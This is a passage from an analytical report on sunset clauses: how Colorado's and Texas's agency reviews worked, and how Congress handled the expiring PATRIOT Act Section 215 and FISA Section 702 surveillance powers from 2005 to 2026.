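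One small example is the Cold Case Task Force, which advises police on investigating unsolved homicides. Its 16 members include prosecutors, police chiefs and relatives of victims. Its only direct costs are occasional travel expenses, which came to $2,081 over two years. COPRRR interviewed task force members, police and prosecutors, and studied other states' laws. Its report, *Cold Case Task Force* (2025), recommended keeping the task force until 2039.

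The office had also recommended renewal in 2011 and 2018, and the legislature agreed both times. In 2011 it also accepted a proposal to add a forensic pathologist. But legislators would probably have renewed such a cheap and uncontroversial body without a review, so the renewals are weak evidence of the reviewers' influence.

### What the Colorado reviews led to

In Colorado's first reviews, legislators abolished or changed more than half of the agencies they examined. In the 1977 session they reviewed 13 agencies, abolished four, merged two and moved another to a different department, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* (1977). In 1980 they reviewed another 13, ended three, consolidated two, modified four and extended four for only a year for further study, according to Stephens's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a report for Common Cause.

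The legislature ended 7 of the 26, or 27 percent. Across all the states with sunset laws, Stephens counted nearly 1,500 reviews by 1982, and almost one in five had ended in termination. Some of these terminations meant very little, since only one of the 16 agencies that Mississippi's legislature scheduled for review in 1980 was still functioning.

Reviews were fairly expensive for such small agencies. Seventeen states gave Stephens cost estimates, which averaged nearly $12,000 per review after Stephens excluded the highest and lowest. At that price, a round of 13 reviews would have cost about $156,000. The median review took 500 hours of staff time. Abolishing a licensing board rarely saved the state much, because licence fees funded many of the boards.

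In 1981 some Colorado legislators tried to repeal the sunset law, but the Senate rejected their bill by 20 votes to 11. The legislature instead made the reviews cheaper by dropping the state auditor's long performance audits, relying on the studies by the Department of Regulatory Agencies, and allowing renewals of ten years instead of six. These changes probably helped the process survive, but they also removed the state auditor, who was the more independent of the two reviewers.

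In 2025 the review office, COPRRR, examined 16 government functions and six advisory committees. Its *2025 Sunset Reviews of Advisory Committees* (2025) recommended letting the Business Intelligence Center Advisory Board end. The office also proposed changes to the law on the Public Utilities Commission. Conservation Colorado's *Sunset Public Utilities Commission* describes how the legislature carried out recommendations from that review in a 2026 act.

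According to The Center Square's *Colorado regulators recommend sunsetting four state programs*, the office reviewed 22 programmes in one year during the pandemic and recommended ending four, or 18 percent. Three were committees or working groups on juvenile justice, ageing and school safety, and the fourth was a scholarship. None licensed a profession. The office also recommended that the state start regulating two occupations, community association managers and veterinary technicians, so it doesn't always favour less regulation.

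Legislatures can more easily follow a reviewer's advice to end an advisory group than advice to end a board that a profession wants to keep. In 1981, Alabama's legislature accepted all but one of its sunset committee's recommendations. It renewed the board that examined social workers, which the committee had recommended ending.

### Reviewing rules before they take effect for good

Woodard and Howe suggest that Colorado's review of agency rules may have changed state government more than its review of the agencies themselves. A new rule expired the June after an agency adopted it unless the legislature continued it. Lawyers on the legislature's staff checked each rule first. In 1987 agencies submitted 411 sets of rules, and the lawyers found problems in 36. Agencies corrected 20 of these informally, and the lawyers took the other 16 to a committee.

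Most of the correction therefore happened before any legislator voted, which supports the argument that the prospect of review improves an agency's conduct. But the lawyers were checking whether rules went beyond their statutes, and a legal rule can still be useless. The Sum & Substance's *2026 Colorado legislative analysis* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law will require agencies to look for outdated or redundant rules at least every five years and present the results to legislative committees, whose members can request a sunset review.

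### How Texas reviews an agency

The Texas reviewers work for the legislature. The Sunset Advisory Commission has 12 members, according to its *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and one member of the public. The commission has its own staff and reviews most agencies every 12 years.

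The agency first writes a self-evaluation, with data on its performance and a list of possible problems. The commission's staff then investigate, beginning with whether Texas still needs the agency. For a licensing agency, they must also ask whether market forces, private certification or other laws could protect the public instead. Anyone can comment to the staff in confidence at this stage, which presumably helps people speak freely if they depend on the agency for a licence or a job.

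The staff publish their findings, and the commission holds a public hearing. At a later meeting, it votes on what to recommend. The commission can order changes to an agency's management on its own, but changes to the law require a sunset bill. That bill goes through the legislature like any other, so members can add or remove provisions and the governor can veto it. An agency that the legislature doesn't renew may continue for up to a year to finish its business, unless the legislature transfers its functions elsewhere.

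The Sunset Advisory Commission's staff later check whether agencies have made the changes. *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025) covers 163 changes, which staff assessed about a year and a half after the legislature approved them. Agencies had completed 68 percent, had another 29 percent in progress, and had done only part of the remaining 3 percent. Four river authorities had completed all 26 of theirs, but the Public Utility Commission and the operator of the Texas power grid had completed only 10 of 26. The overall rate therefore depends a good deal on how many of the changes were easy.

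The check also found problems that a count of abolished agencies would not show. In 2023 the legislature abolished the Anatomical Board, which oversaw the donation of bodies to science, and gave its work to the Funeral Service Commission. Funeral commission officials told the staff that some former board members did not cooperate, and that the board had stopped collecting fees during the transfer and had lost access to old records on a website. The funeral commission itself had no executive director for several months of 2024 and failed to submit two of the four progress reports it owed the legislature. Texas has scheduled the commission for a limited sunset review in 2026–27.

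### The commission's record in numbers

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals since 1977:

| Result | Number | Share of 603 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with functions transferred or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Either of these | 96 | 16% |

These shares understate an agency's risk over its lifetime, because the legislature reviews the same agencies repeatedly. An agency abolished at its fourth review counts as four reviews but only one abolition. If the risk of outright abolition is 7 percent at every review, an agency has a 25 percent chance of being abolished outright over four reviews, or about 48 years. If the risk of abolition of either kind is 16 percent, the chance is about 50 percent.

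The shares also include reviews that could not have ended in abolition, such as those of Texas river authorities and of agencies that the state constitution created. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) lists 12 entities, nine of which the legislature could not have abolished under the sunset law. The legislature renewed two of the other three and abolished the third, the Texas Lottery Commission. Counting only those three raises the abolition rate from one in twelve to one in three, but three agencies are too few to support a conclusion.

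Texas also seems to have moved from abolishing agencies towards merging them. An older tally by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed 37 agencies abolished outright and 41 abolished with their functions transferred. If the two tallies use the same definitions, only 5 of the 18 abolitions since then have been outright. Another agency usually takes over the function, and it may run it better or just have more to do. When the commission reviewed the Department of Licensing and Regulation in 2020–21, it found that decades of taking on new and troubled programmes had stretched the department. In 2023 the legislature attached the veterinary board to the department for four years, and in 2025 it added the lottery.

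The Texas commission reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. This is limited evidence that legislators listen to reviewers, because ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who decide which staff proposals to adopt and can leave out those with no chance of passing. The figure also counts a standard requirement for public comment at board meetings the same as a rewrite of parole policy. In 2025 the legislature adopted 78 percent of the recommended changes to the law but only 57 percent of the funding recommendations.

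The legislators on Texas's sunset commission usually sponsor the bills that follow its reviews. In 2025 commission members in both chambers sponsored the sunset bills for the prison system, the information technology department, the ethics commission and the four river authorities. Colorado's process does not give its reviewers sponsors in this way, although the committee that hears their report usually handles the bill later. A 2022 proposal to re-establish a Colorado committee for these reviews failed.

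### What the savings figure includes

The Texas commission estimates that its work has saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it. That total includes forecasts, such as the $135 million over five years added by the 2025 reviews. This figure combines $151 million in expected savings from the prison system with the net cost of changes elsewhere. The staff assume that the prison department will place inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster, as the new law requires. If it doesn't, most of the savings will disappear. The figure also includes a cost of about $576,000 for changes to the ethics commission, although the legislature did not pass that bill.

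The return may also have fallen over time. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated Texas saved $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009 at a cost of $28.6 million, or about $27 per dollar spent. The commission's newer figures imply total costs of about $65 million. If the two estimates are comparable, the state has since saved about $316 million at a cost of $36 million, or roughly $9 per dollar. Such a decline would fit the Archbridge Institute's finding that gains came mainly in the early review cycles.

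Terminations seem to have slowed nationwide too. States ended 271 boards and agencies in the first six years after Colorado's law, but only 54 more by January 1989, according to Richard Kearney's 1990 survey.

### From staff findings to the end of the Texas Lottery Commission

The lottery commission's end shows how far a review can change a decision. The sunset staff found that the agency's commissioners were often passive in critical functions, which left the agency without a clear plan for its future. They also found inefficiencies in its regulation of charitable bingo. The Sunset Commission then ordered a second review of the agency's leadership and of possible ways to regulate couriers, the businesses that buy lottery tickets for customers.

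Meanwhile the lottery was attracting public attention after a group won a $95 million jackpot in April 2023 by buying nearly every possible combination of numbers. The Sunset Commission says the legislature acted after the commission's two reports and "a series of missteps by the agency".

Legislators did not pass the sunset bill that would have continued the agency. They instead passed SB 3070, which abolished it and moved the lottery and bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. The law included many of the Sunset Commission's recommendations, but it also banned couriers and limited how many tickets anyone can buy in one transaction. It requires another, narrower review of the lottery in 2028–29.

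This was genuine reconsideration by the test in the first section, because legislators had new evidence and several alternatives, and they ended an agency they could have renewed. It is less clear how much the expiry date contributed, since the jackpot might have led to reform anyway and the sponsors of SB 3070 did not sit on the Sunset Commission. But the reviewers had already documented weak leadership and drafted changes, so legislators did not have to rely on news reports alone.

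The other sunset bill to fail in 2025 concerned the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces rules on political disclosure. The legislature can't abolish this agency through the sunset process, so it could drop the bill without consequences, and the next review is 12 years away. The bills for the four river authorities passed, even though the legislature can't abolish those authorities either. Those bills had no estimated cost and probably few opponents. An expiry date may therefore matter most when the proposed changes would inconvenience someone powerful, such as the legislators who have to comply with the ethics commission's disclosure rules.

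### The medical board and the plumbing board

Legislators can use a renewal for other purposes even when the review is good. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire, as were four smaller boards for psychologists, counsellors, social workers and family therapists. A House bill to renew them failed when conservative members delayed business until a deadline passed. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick then used the unfinished renewal to press the House for limits on property taxes and a bill restricting which public toilets transgender people could use.

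The regular session ended without a renewal. Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July, putting the renewal first on a long agenda. The legislature quickly extended the boards for two years, but the bathroom bill failed. The dispute had almost nothing to do with how well the state regulated doctors. The expiry date gave Patrick leverage to help bring about a special session, but not enough to get everything he wanted.

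The legislature later reconsidered the four smaller boards and, in 2019, put them under a single Behavioral Health Executive Council, after sunset staff had found serious backlogs in handling licence applications and complaints. The expiry date first served as leverage in bargaining and then, after it was extended, led to a change based on evidence.

The plumbing board expired by accident in the same year. The Sunset Commission had recommended transferring the board's work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. The House voted down the final version of the bill to do this in the last days of the session, and the legislature adjourned without passing another bill to continue the board. Legislators had disagreed about who should license plumbers, but few if any wanted the state to stop licensing them.

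Governor Abbott kept the plumbing board going with an executive order under his disaster powers, arguing that Texas still needed plumbers to recover from Hurricane Harvey. The legislature renewed the board in 2021. Stephens reports a similar case in Arizona in 1980, when the governor re-established an agency the legislature had terminated. Sunset laws are supposed to strengthen legislatures against governors, but a governor who can rescue an expired agency gains power when it lapses. The legislature's threat to end an agency is also less credible if people expect the governor to rescue it.

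### Whether must-pass bills serve special interests

The Texas Public Policy Foundation argues that special interests use sunset renewal bills to expand government because the legislature has to pass them. For example, a trade group whose proposal could never get through a committee on its own might persuade a member to add it to the bill that renews the group's licensing board.

The foundation wants to remove the "must pass" provision, limit the Sunset Commission mostly to abolishing and consolidating agencies, and leave policy changes to ordinary legislative committees. This would give legislators fewer chances to add unrelated provisions, but would also prevent many of the reforms that reviewers recommend. For example, a commission that could only keep or abolish the prison department would have to keep it, whatever problems its staff found.

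Stephens's survey gives the foundation some support, although Common Cause campaigned for sunset laws. In most states the average hearing attracted 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals. When legislators voted against a reviewer's recommendation, the main reason was pressure from professional associations. Staff research can counter this pressure only if legislators are willing to use it.

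In 1980, Florida's legislature ended the state's regulation of trucking despite vigorous lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association. A report in the Alaska Legislature's files describes the review before that decision as one of Florida's most intensive. The industry wanted to keep regulation, which is common when licences protect existing firms from competitors. Because the regulation was due to expire, the industry had to win a renewal rather than just block a repeal.

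The original Texas law of 1977 allowed only one agency in each sunset bill, except when legislators were consolidating several. This makes it harder to hide a weak agency's renewal among popular ones, but doesn't stop a lobbyist from adding a clause about the agency itself.

### States that abandoned sunset review

Some states rejected automatic termination before trying it. Virginia's legislative auditors, JLARC, spent much of 1977 studying the idea and heard about Colorado's experience. In JLARC's *The Sunset Phenomenon* (1978), a majority of the study committee concluded that the costs would exceed the benefits. They proposed regular evaluations without expiry dates. They also warned that most sunset laws set no clear measures of performance, so decisions depended on opinion instead of fact.

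North Carolina adopted automatic termination but gave it up in 1981. In a survey, 32 states said they had once had a sunset process, and half of them had eliminated it by 2001, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Baugus and Bose list only five states that had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, so the half that had eliminated the process probably included states that had stopped reviewing agencies but kept some expiry dates.

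South Carolina is the clearest example of the risk of relying on reviewers alone. Over 20 years, its Legislative Audit Council carried out 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but the state ended only two, both minor. The legislature abolished the process in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved.

Baugus and Bose note that Florida repealed its sunset statute in 2011, three decades after it had deregulated trucking. Even in Texas, O. H. Harris, a state senator who had served twice on the Sunset Commission, proposed abolishing it in the 1990s because he thought it was no longer useful. A repeal can mean that a sunset process has already cleared its backlog, but South Carolina's process never seems to have had much effect.

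Workload also matters. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did much the same the next year. Tennessee's reviewers chose where to spend their time, setting aside 6,000 hours for the department of mental health and fewer than 50 for four small agricultural boards. Stephens says Texas can handle many reviews because its staff is well funded and professional. Even a good staff depends on the legislature to act on its work.

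### Reform as the main output of review

Defenders of sunset review say it should not be judged by how many agencies it abolishes. Stephens complained of a "body count" mentality and wrote that the threat of termination was meant to force a review. The early record was better by that standard. By 1982, legislatures had modified almost half of the agencies they had reviewed and renewed a little over a third with little or no change. These figures exclude one state that renewed a very large number of agencies without change.

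A third of the states also told Stephens that they had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review. Almost half said that reviews had led them to require public members on boards, which can weaken a profession's control over its own regulator. In a small sample of later reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five renewals without them, two abolitions and one deferred decision.

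To some extent, this defence changes the standard for success after the fact. The Texas legislature created its process partly to limit the growth of government, and politicians elsewhere promised savings. Benjamin Cardin, then speaker of Maryland's House of Delegates, admitted that "Sunset was oversold" but thought it had become a valuable form of oversight. A legislature can review an agency without threatening to end it, as Virginia proposed to do. So if reform is the goal, defenders need to show that the expiry date helps to achieve it.

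The count of abolished agencies can leave out large reforms in Texas. The Sunset Commission says that in the two legislative sessions before 2025, the sunset process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. They covered low-risk work such as training guard dogs and teaching real estate courses. Abolishing a small board, which would be counted, would usually affect far fewer people.

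The overhaul of Texas's alcohol laws is the best evidence that an expiry date itself can prompt reform. When Sunset Commission staff reviewed the Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018–19, the state's alcohol laws had changed little since 1935, just after Prohibition. The legislature cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36, put beer and ale under the same rules, and let small brewpubs sell malt drinks to take away. The Sunset Commission mentions no scandal behind these changes in its account. But Texas had been reviewing agencies about every 12 years since 1977, so the alcohol agency should have faced an expiry date more than once before, and most of the 1935 system had stayed in place.

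## The USA PATRIOT Act renewals, 2005 to 2020

Sunset staff in Texas can study an agency's files and publish their findings. Congress had a harder task with the surveillance powers of the USA PATRIOT Act, because the most important facts about them were secret until 2013. One provision, Section 215, came up for renewal both before and after a leak revealed how the government was using it. Comparing those renewals helps separate the effect of the expiry date from that of the disclosure.

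### The powers that Congress made temporary

Most of the USA PATRIOT Act was permanent from the start. *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), by the digital rights group CDT, counted more than 150 provisions, of which only 16 would expire on 31 December 2005. CDT considered some of the 16 uncontroversial, and noted that some of the Act's most controversial provisions had no expiry date. The 16 would expire more than a year after the 2004 presidential election, so a new Congress would decide whether to renew them.

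The 16 provisions concerned surveillance. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) suggests that Congress may have chosen expiry dates because of worries about the balance between national security and civil liberties. Two of these provisions, and a third power that Congress added in 2004, remained temporary until 2020.

Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who keeps changing phones. A court order no longer had to name in advance every company required to help. The 2004 addition, known as the "lone wolf" provision, allowed surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without evidence of a link to a foreign group. It grew out of the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the FBI detained in August 2001. Agents suspected a plot involving airliners but thought they lacked the evidence of a foreign link needed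 to search his laptop.

Section 215 expanded the FBI's power to obtain records under FISA. Before 2001, the FBI could obtain them from only four kinds of business: common carriers (such as airlines), hotels and other lodgings, storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person whose records it sought was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things", and the FBI only had to specify that it wanted them for a suitable investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, issued the orders. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

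### The debate of 2005 and 2006

According to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*, the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks wanted each power to expire unless the president could show that it materially improved security and that officials were supervising its use properly. FindLaw's commentator thought the public evidence often fell short of this standard. Agencies had offered anecdotes, and a file released by Senator Jon Kyl indicated that the Justice Department had not met requests for a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions.

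In July 2005 the House passed a bill that made almost all the controversial provisions permanent with only small amendments (JURIST, *PATRIOT Games*, 2006). The Senate passed its own version. The two chambers then agreed on a joint text, but in December only 52 senators voted to end debate on it, eight fewer than necessary. Congress twice extended the powers for about five weeks to gain time (Doyle, *USA Patriot Act Sunset*, 2006).

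The renewal, which the Senate passed by 89 votes to 10 in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and extended the other two, along with the lone wolf provision, to the end of 2009. It also tightened the law by requiring the FBI to give reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an investigation. Librarians had objected strongly to Section 215, and one of three senior FBI officials now had to approve requests for library, bookshop or medical records. Recipients could challenge an order in court. Agents normally had to tell the court within ten days when a roving wiretap moved to a new phone or place.

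Members had alternatives before them and changed the law, so this was a fairly serious review. But most did not know that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since shortly after the 2001 attacks, under a different claim of authority. Less than three months after the renewal, the FISA court allowed the agency to continue under Section 215. Congress had added the word "relevant" as a limit, but the court accepted that everyone's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations and allowed the programme on that basis.

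### The clean renewals of 2010 and 2011

Congress changed only the expiry dates at the next two renewals. After the two-month extension at the end of 2009, it renewed the three powers for a year in February 2010. The House passed the one-year renewal 315 to 97, and the Senate passed it without a roll call.

A year later Congress passed another short extension, to 27 May 2011. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 12 (Voteview, *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 19*). Members were supposed to use the time to discuss amendments. In May, Senate leaders put a four-year extension into a bill about small-business programmes. The Association of Research Libraries (2011) reported minimal debate in the Senate and 30 minutes of discussion in the House. The Senate passed the bill by 72 votes to 23 and the House by 250 to 153 (LegiScan, *Votes*). President Obama was abroad, so he had the bill signed by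 autopen just before midnight, when the powers would have expired.

Senator Ron Wyden, who had served on the Intelligence Committee for over a decade, warned that the public would be angry when it learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. "It is almost as if there are two PATRIOT Acts," he said (Congressional Record, *Senate Debate on PATRIOT Act Extension*, 2011). Wyden proposed an amendment on secret law, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group, reported that it never came to a vote. Dianne Feinstein, the Intelligence Committee's chair, promised instead that the committee would look at the problem. Senator Mark Udall proposed a change to Section 215, and Senator Rand Paul offered two amendments, which the Senate did not accept.

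Officials and Senate leaders warned of serious harm if the powers lapsed even briefly. The Cato Institute's *Manufactured Panic over Patriot Act* ridiculed these warnings.

### What most members did not know

Wyden could not tell the public what the secret interpretation was. The government later described the programme in court, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set out the details in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Phone companies gave the NSA daily records of who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what callers said. An analyst would start with a number linked to a suspected terrorist group and search for every number in contact with it, a step called a hop. The analyst could then make a second hop, to the contacts of those contacts, and a third. If each number has 40 contacts and none overlap, three hops reach more than 65,000 numbers.

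Before the 2010 vote, the intelligence committees asked the executive to let every member of Congress read about the programme. Members could read a classified paper in a secure room for a limited time, but they could not bring staff or discuss the programme with them afterwards. In 2011 the Senate committee shared a similar paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. Most House members therefore voted on Section 215 that year without access to the paper explaining the programme it was used to authorise.

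Access to the paper does not seem to have made senators more sceptical. About 76 percent of senators voting in May 2011 supported the extension, compared with 62 percent in the House. The chambers differ in many ways, and nobody has published how many senators read the paper. But a member who reads a secret document and can't discuss it with staff, experts or voters would find it hard to challenge.

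Some members did supervise the programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) said that in seven years of oversight it had found no official who wilfully broke the rules. But a renewal raises broader questions than compliance, because officials can follow every rule of a programme that is useless or that Congress never authorized.

Secrecy also undermined the accountability that Hamilton expected from a public vote. The government argued that Congress had approved the bulk collection by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The Second Circuit replied that Congress could not have approved a programme that many members, and the entire public, did not know about. An oversight board had already rejected the same argument, warning that accepting it would make it harder for voters to hold their representatives accountable (quoted in Techdirt's *Civil Liberties Board Completely Destroys Arguments*,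 2014).

### The same provision after the disclosure

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published an order, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records every day. The government then acknowledged the wider programme. In January 2014 President Obama cut the number of hops to two and required a FISA court judge to approve each starting number, changes that needed neither a new law nor an expiry date.

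The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, reported the same month. According to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), all the Board's members agreed that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots", and a majority concluded that Section 215 did not permit it. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the report within three weeks.

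Even so, Congress did not change the law. The House passed a reform bill in May 2014, but some supporters abandoned it because it no longer ended bulk collection. In November, 17 months after the leak and 10 months after the board's report, the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 needed to take up a stronger version. Section 215 was not due to expire for more than six months, so the programme continued by default.

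The Second Circuit ruled on 7 May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The court did not order the NSA to stop, partly because the provision was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating its future.

The ruling also changed the effect of renewing Section 215 unchanged. The lawyer Stewart Baker told Law360, in *NSA Data Collection Ruling To Fuel Congressional Action* (2015), that because everyone now knew about the programme, there would be a good argument that renewing the section meant approving the programme. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015) pointed out that, if the decision stood, such a renewal would at most preserve the existing position while the litigation continued. Supporters who wanted a secure legal basis for bulk collection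 would have to ask Congress for it openly.

### What the deadline added

The House passed a new reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88 on 13 May. On 23 May the Senate voted 57 to 42 to take it up, again short of the 60 votes needed. A motion to consider a clean two-month extension also failed, by 45 to 54. The three powers expired on 1 June. The next day the Senate passed the House's bill by 67 votes to 32, and it became law.

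Senators had the same leak, board report and court ruling to consider on 2 June as on 23 May, but the default had changed. In November 2014, 42 senators could keep the programme going by blocking a bill. Once Section 215 had expired, blocking a bill would keep the programme from returning and leave the government without the other two powers. Ten more senators voted yes after the deadline passed, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered, although a vote to take up a bill is not quite the same as a vote to pass it.

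The 2011 renewal suggests that a deadline alone would not have been enough to produce the changes of 2015. In 2011 Congress faced the same provision, the same threat of a lapse and the same programme, which was still secret, and it changed only the expiry date. Critics could object but could not explain publicly what they objected to. The comparison is imperfect because the administration also supported changes by 2015, although its support, too, followed the disclosure.

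Bulk collection might have ended eventually even without an expiry date. The government could have stopped applying for the FISA court orders, which it had to renew every 90 days, or lost further cases. But the Second Circuit had interpreted only the statute, which Congress could have changed, and other courts were still considering similar cases. The deadline's clearest effect was to make Congress settle the matter in June 2015, when it banned bulk collection of all records under Section 215, not just phone records.

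The new law limited what the government collected by requiring each order to use a specific term, such as a person, account or device. An order could not cover an entire postcode or all the customers of one phone company. The sponsors also created a narrower power over phone records as a concession to the intelligence agencies, according to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*. If Alice, a suspect, had called Bob, and Bob had called Charles, one order could cover both calls. Congress allowed bulk collection to continue for another 180 days. Opponents asked the Second Circuit to stop it sooner, but the court refused because Congress had authorized the transition (Jurecic 2015, *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper*).

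This outcome partly contradicts Berman, who argued in 2013 that sunset clauses do not correct overreaching anti-terrorism laws. The renewals of 2010 and 2011 fit that argument well. In 2015 Congress did correct the law at an expiry date, but only after an unauthorized leak gave members and the public information earlier reviews had lacked.

### The lapse of March 2020

In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive under the new phone-records power, and that it was deleting three years of data. It suspended the programme in August 2019. The oversight board, PCLOB, says the agency weighed the programme's intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data quality. The board completed a report on the programme partly to help Congress with the coming renewal, so in this case the expiry date did encourage the board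 to provide evidence.

Congress was not ready by the deadline of 15 December 2019, so it put a three-month extension in a stopgap spending law. On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill that would have ended the phone-records power and stopped the government from using Section 215 to obtain location data. Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee opposed the bill and threatened to filibuster it, delaying a vote through prolonged debate, as the coronavirus was spreading. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Senate leader Mitch McConnell postponed the vote and proposed another temporary extension, which the House never passed.

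Members feared a lapse less than they had in 2011. Three days before the deadline, one senator said in the Congressional Record (2020) that Section 215 would revert to a narrower version rather than disappear. EFF, a digital rights group, also noted that the intelligence agencies had reported no disruption from the short lapse in 2015.

The powers expired on 15 March. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16, but President Trump threatened a veto. The House asked for negotiations on 1 June, and nothing further happened. Both chambers had voted within about nine weeks to renew the powers in some form, but the powers remained expired because the two sides could not agree on the terms.

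### The five questions applied to each renewal

The table applies the test from the first section. It leaves out the stopgaps that preceded the renewals of 2006, 2010 and 2011.

| Decision | New evidence | Alternatives considered | Real chance of failure | Text changed | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 renewal | Some, much of it anecdotal | Yes | Small | Yes | Yes |
| February 2010 renewal | Classified paper only | Proposed, then dropped | Small | No | House only |
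| May 2011 renewal | Classified paper, withheld from most of the House | Proposed, none adopted | Small | No | Yes |
| June 2015 renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late 2019 extension | Yes, but not used | No | Small | No | Only on the spending law |
| March 2020 lapse | Yes | Yes | Renewal failed | Older text returned | On rival bills, none on ending the powers |

The third question requires the most judgement. The two stopgaps of early 2006 suggest that senators were willing to reject a particular text but not to lose the powers. The threat of a lapse was real in 2015, when senators rejected a clean extension nine days before the deadline and then let the powers expire.

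### What the lapse ended and what continued

When the powers expired, the relevant parts of FISA returned to their wording of 25 October 2001. For new investigations, the FBI could use FISA to get records from only the four original kinds of business, and it again needed specific facts about the person concerned. It could no longer get new roving wiretaps that required help from unnamed companies, or target a lone wolf.

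However, a transition clause kept the powers in force for investigations that began before the deadline and for offences that began or occurred before it. The New York Times (2020) noted that the FBI has open-ended investigations into groups such as al-Qaeda and Russian and Chinese spy agencies. A newly discovered suspect may therefore fall under an investigation that agents opened years earlier.

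The Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that October that the FBI had not used the expired powers in new investigations, but had used the exception in a limited number of older ones. It said the lapse had created "critical gaps". The FBI could sometimes use grand jury subpoenas or other tools instead, but not where a foreigner under investigation had no apparent link to a crime. The department called all three powers vital. By its own account, however, it had never used the lone wolf provision in the five years to September 2009, and Congress had still renewed that provision several times.

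Congress has not restored the powers. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, describes two versions of the records law, both in effect. The FISA court issued six orders for business records in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. The office found none under the narrower version, which applies to new investigations. The three orders in 2025 had three targets but produced an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers.

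## FISA Section 702, from routine renewal to the lapse of June 2026

Section 215 stayed expired after 2020 because the two chambers and the president could not agree on how to renew it. On 12 June 2026 Section 702, a much larger surveillance power in the same Act, expired in a similar deadlock. Congress had renewed it three times, and the House had voted for a fourth renewal six weeks earlier. Section 702 would be listed as terminated in a count of expired laws, but many of the legislators who blocked its renewal said they would accept renewal on other terms.

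### What Section 702 allowed

FISA normally requires the government to show a judge probable cause that each person it wants to watch is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress lifted that requirement for foreigners abroad through Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out how agencies would choose targets and handle and search the messages they collected. The FISA court reviewed these procedures once a year but did not approve individual targets. The government could then order phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

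anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. Some targets phone or write to Americans, so agencies collect Americans' messages as well. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. Critics object that an agent would need a warrant to get the same messages from that person's email provider. Officials reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that a warrant requirement would make the tool less effective. A warrant requires probable cause, and an agent checking whether foreign hackers have broken into a hospital's network usually has no reason to suspect the hospital of a crime.

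### The renewals of 2012, 2018 and 2024

| Renewal | House vote | Senate vote | Change to the text | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | None of substance | End of 2017 |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Court order for some FBI searches | End of 2023 |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Stricter FBI search rules, more companies covered | April 2026 |

The 2012 renewal extended Section 702 without changing it, and the Senate passed it three days before the deadline. Senators voted 52 to 43 against an amendment from Ron Wyden that would have required a report on how the law affected Americans' privacy, which could have informed the next renewal. Six months later, Edward Snowden's leaks gave the public its first detailed account of how agencies used Section 702.

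By 2018 members could debate the programme openly and had real alternatives. The House rejected a broad reform with a warrant requirement by 233 votes to 183. The final law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages found through certain searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. The FBI obtained no such orders over the next five years. A change in the text is one sign of genuine reconsideration, but this change seems to have had little effect on what agents did.

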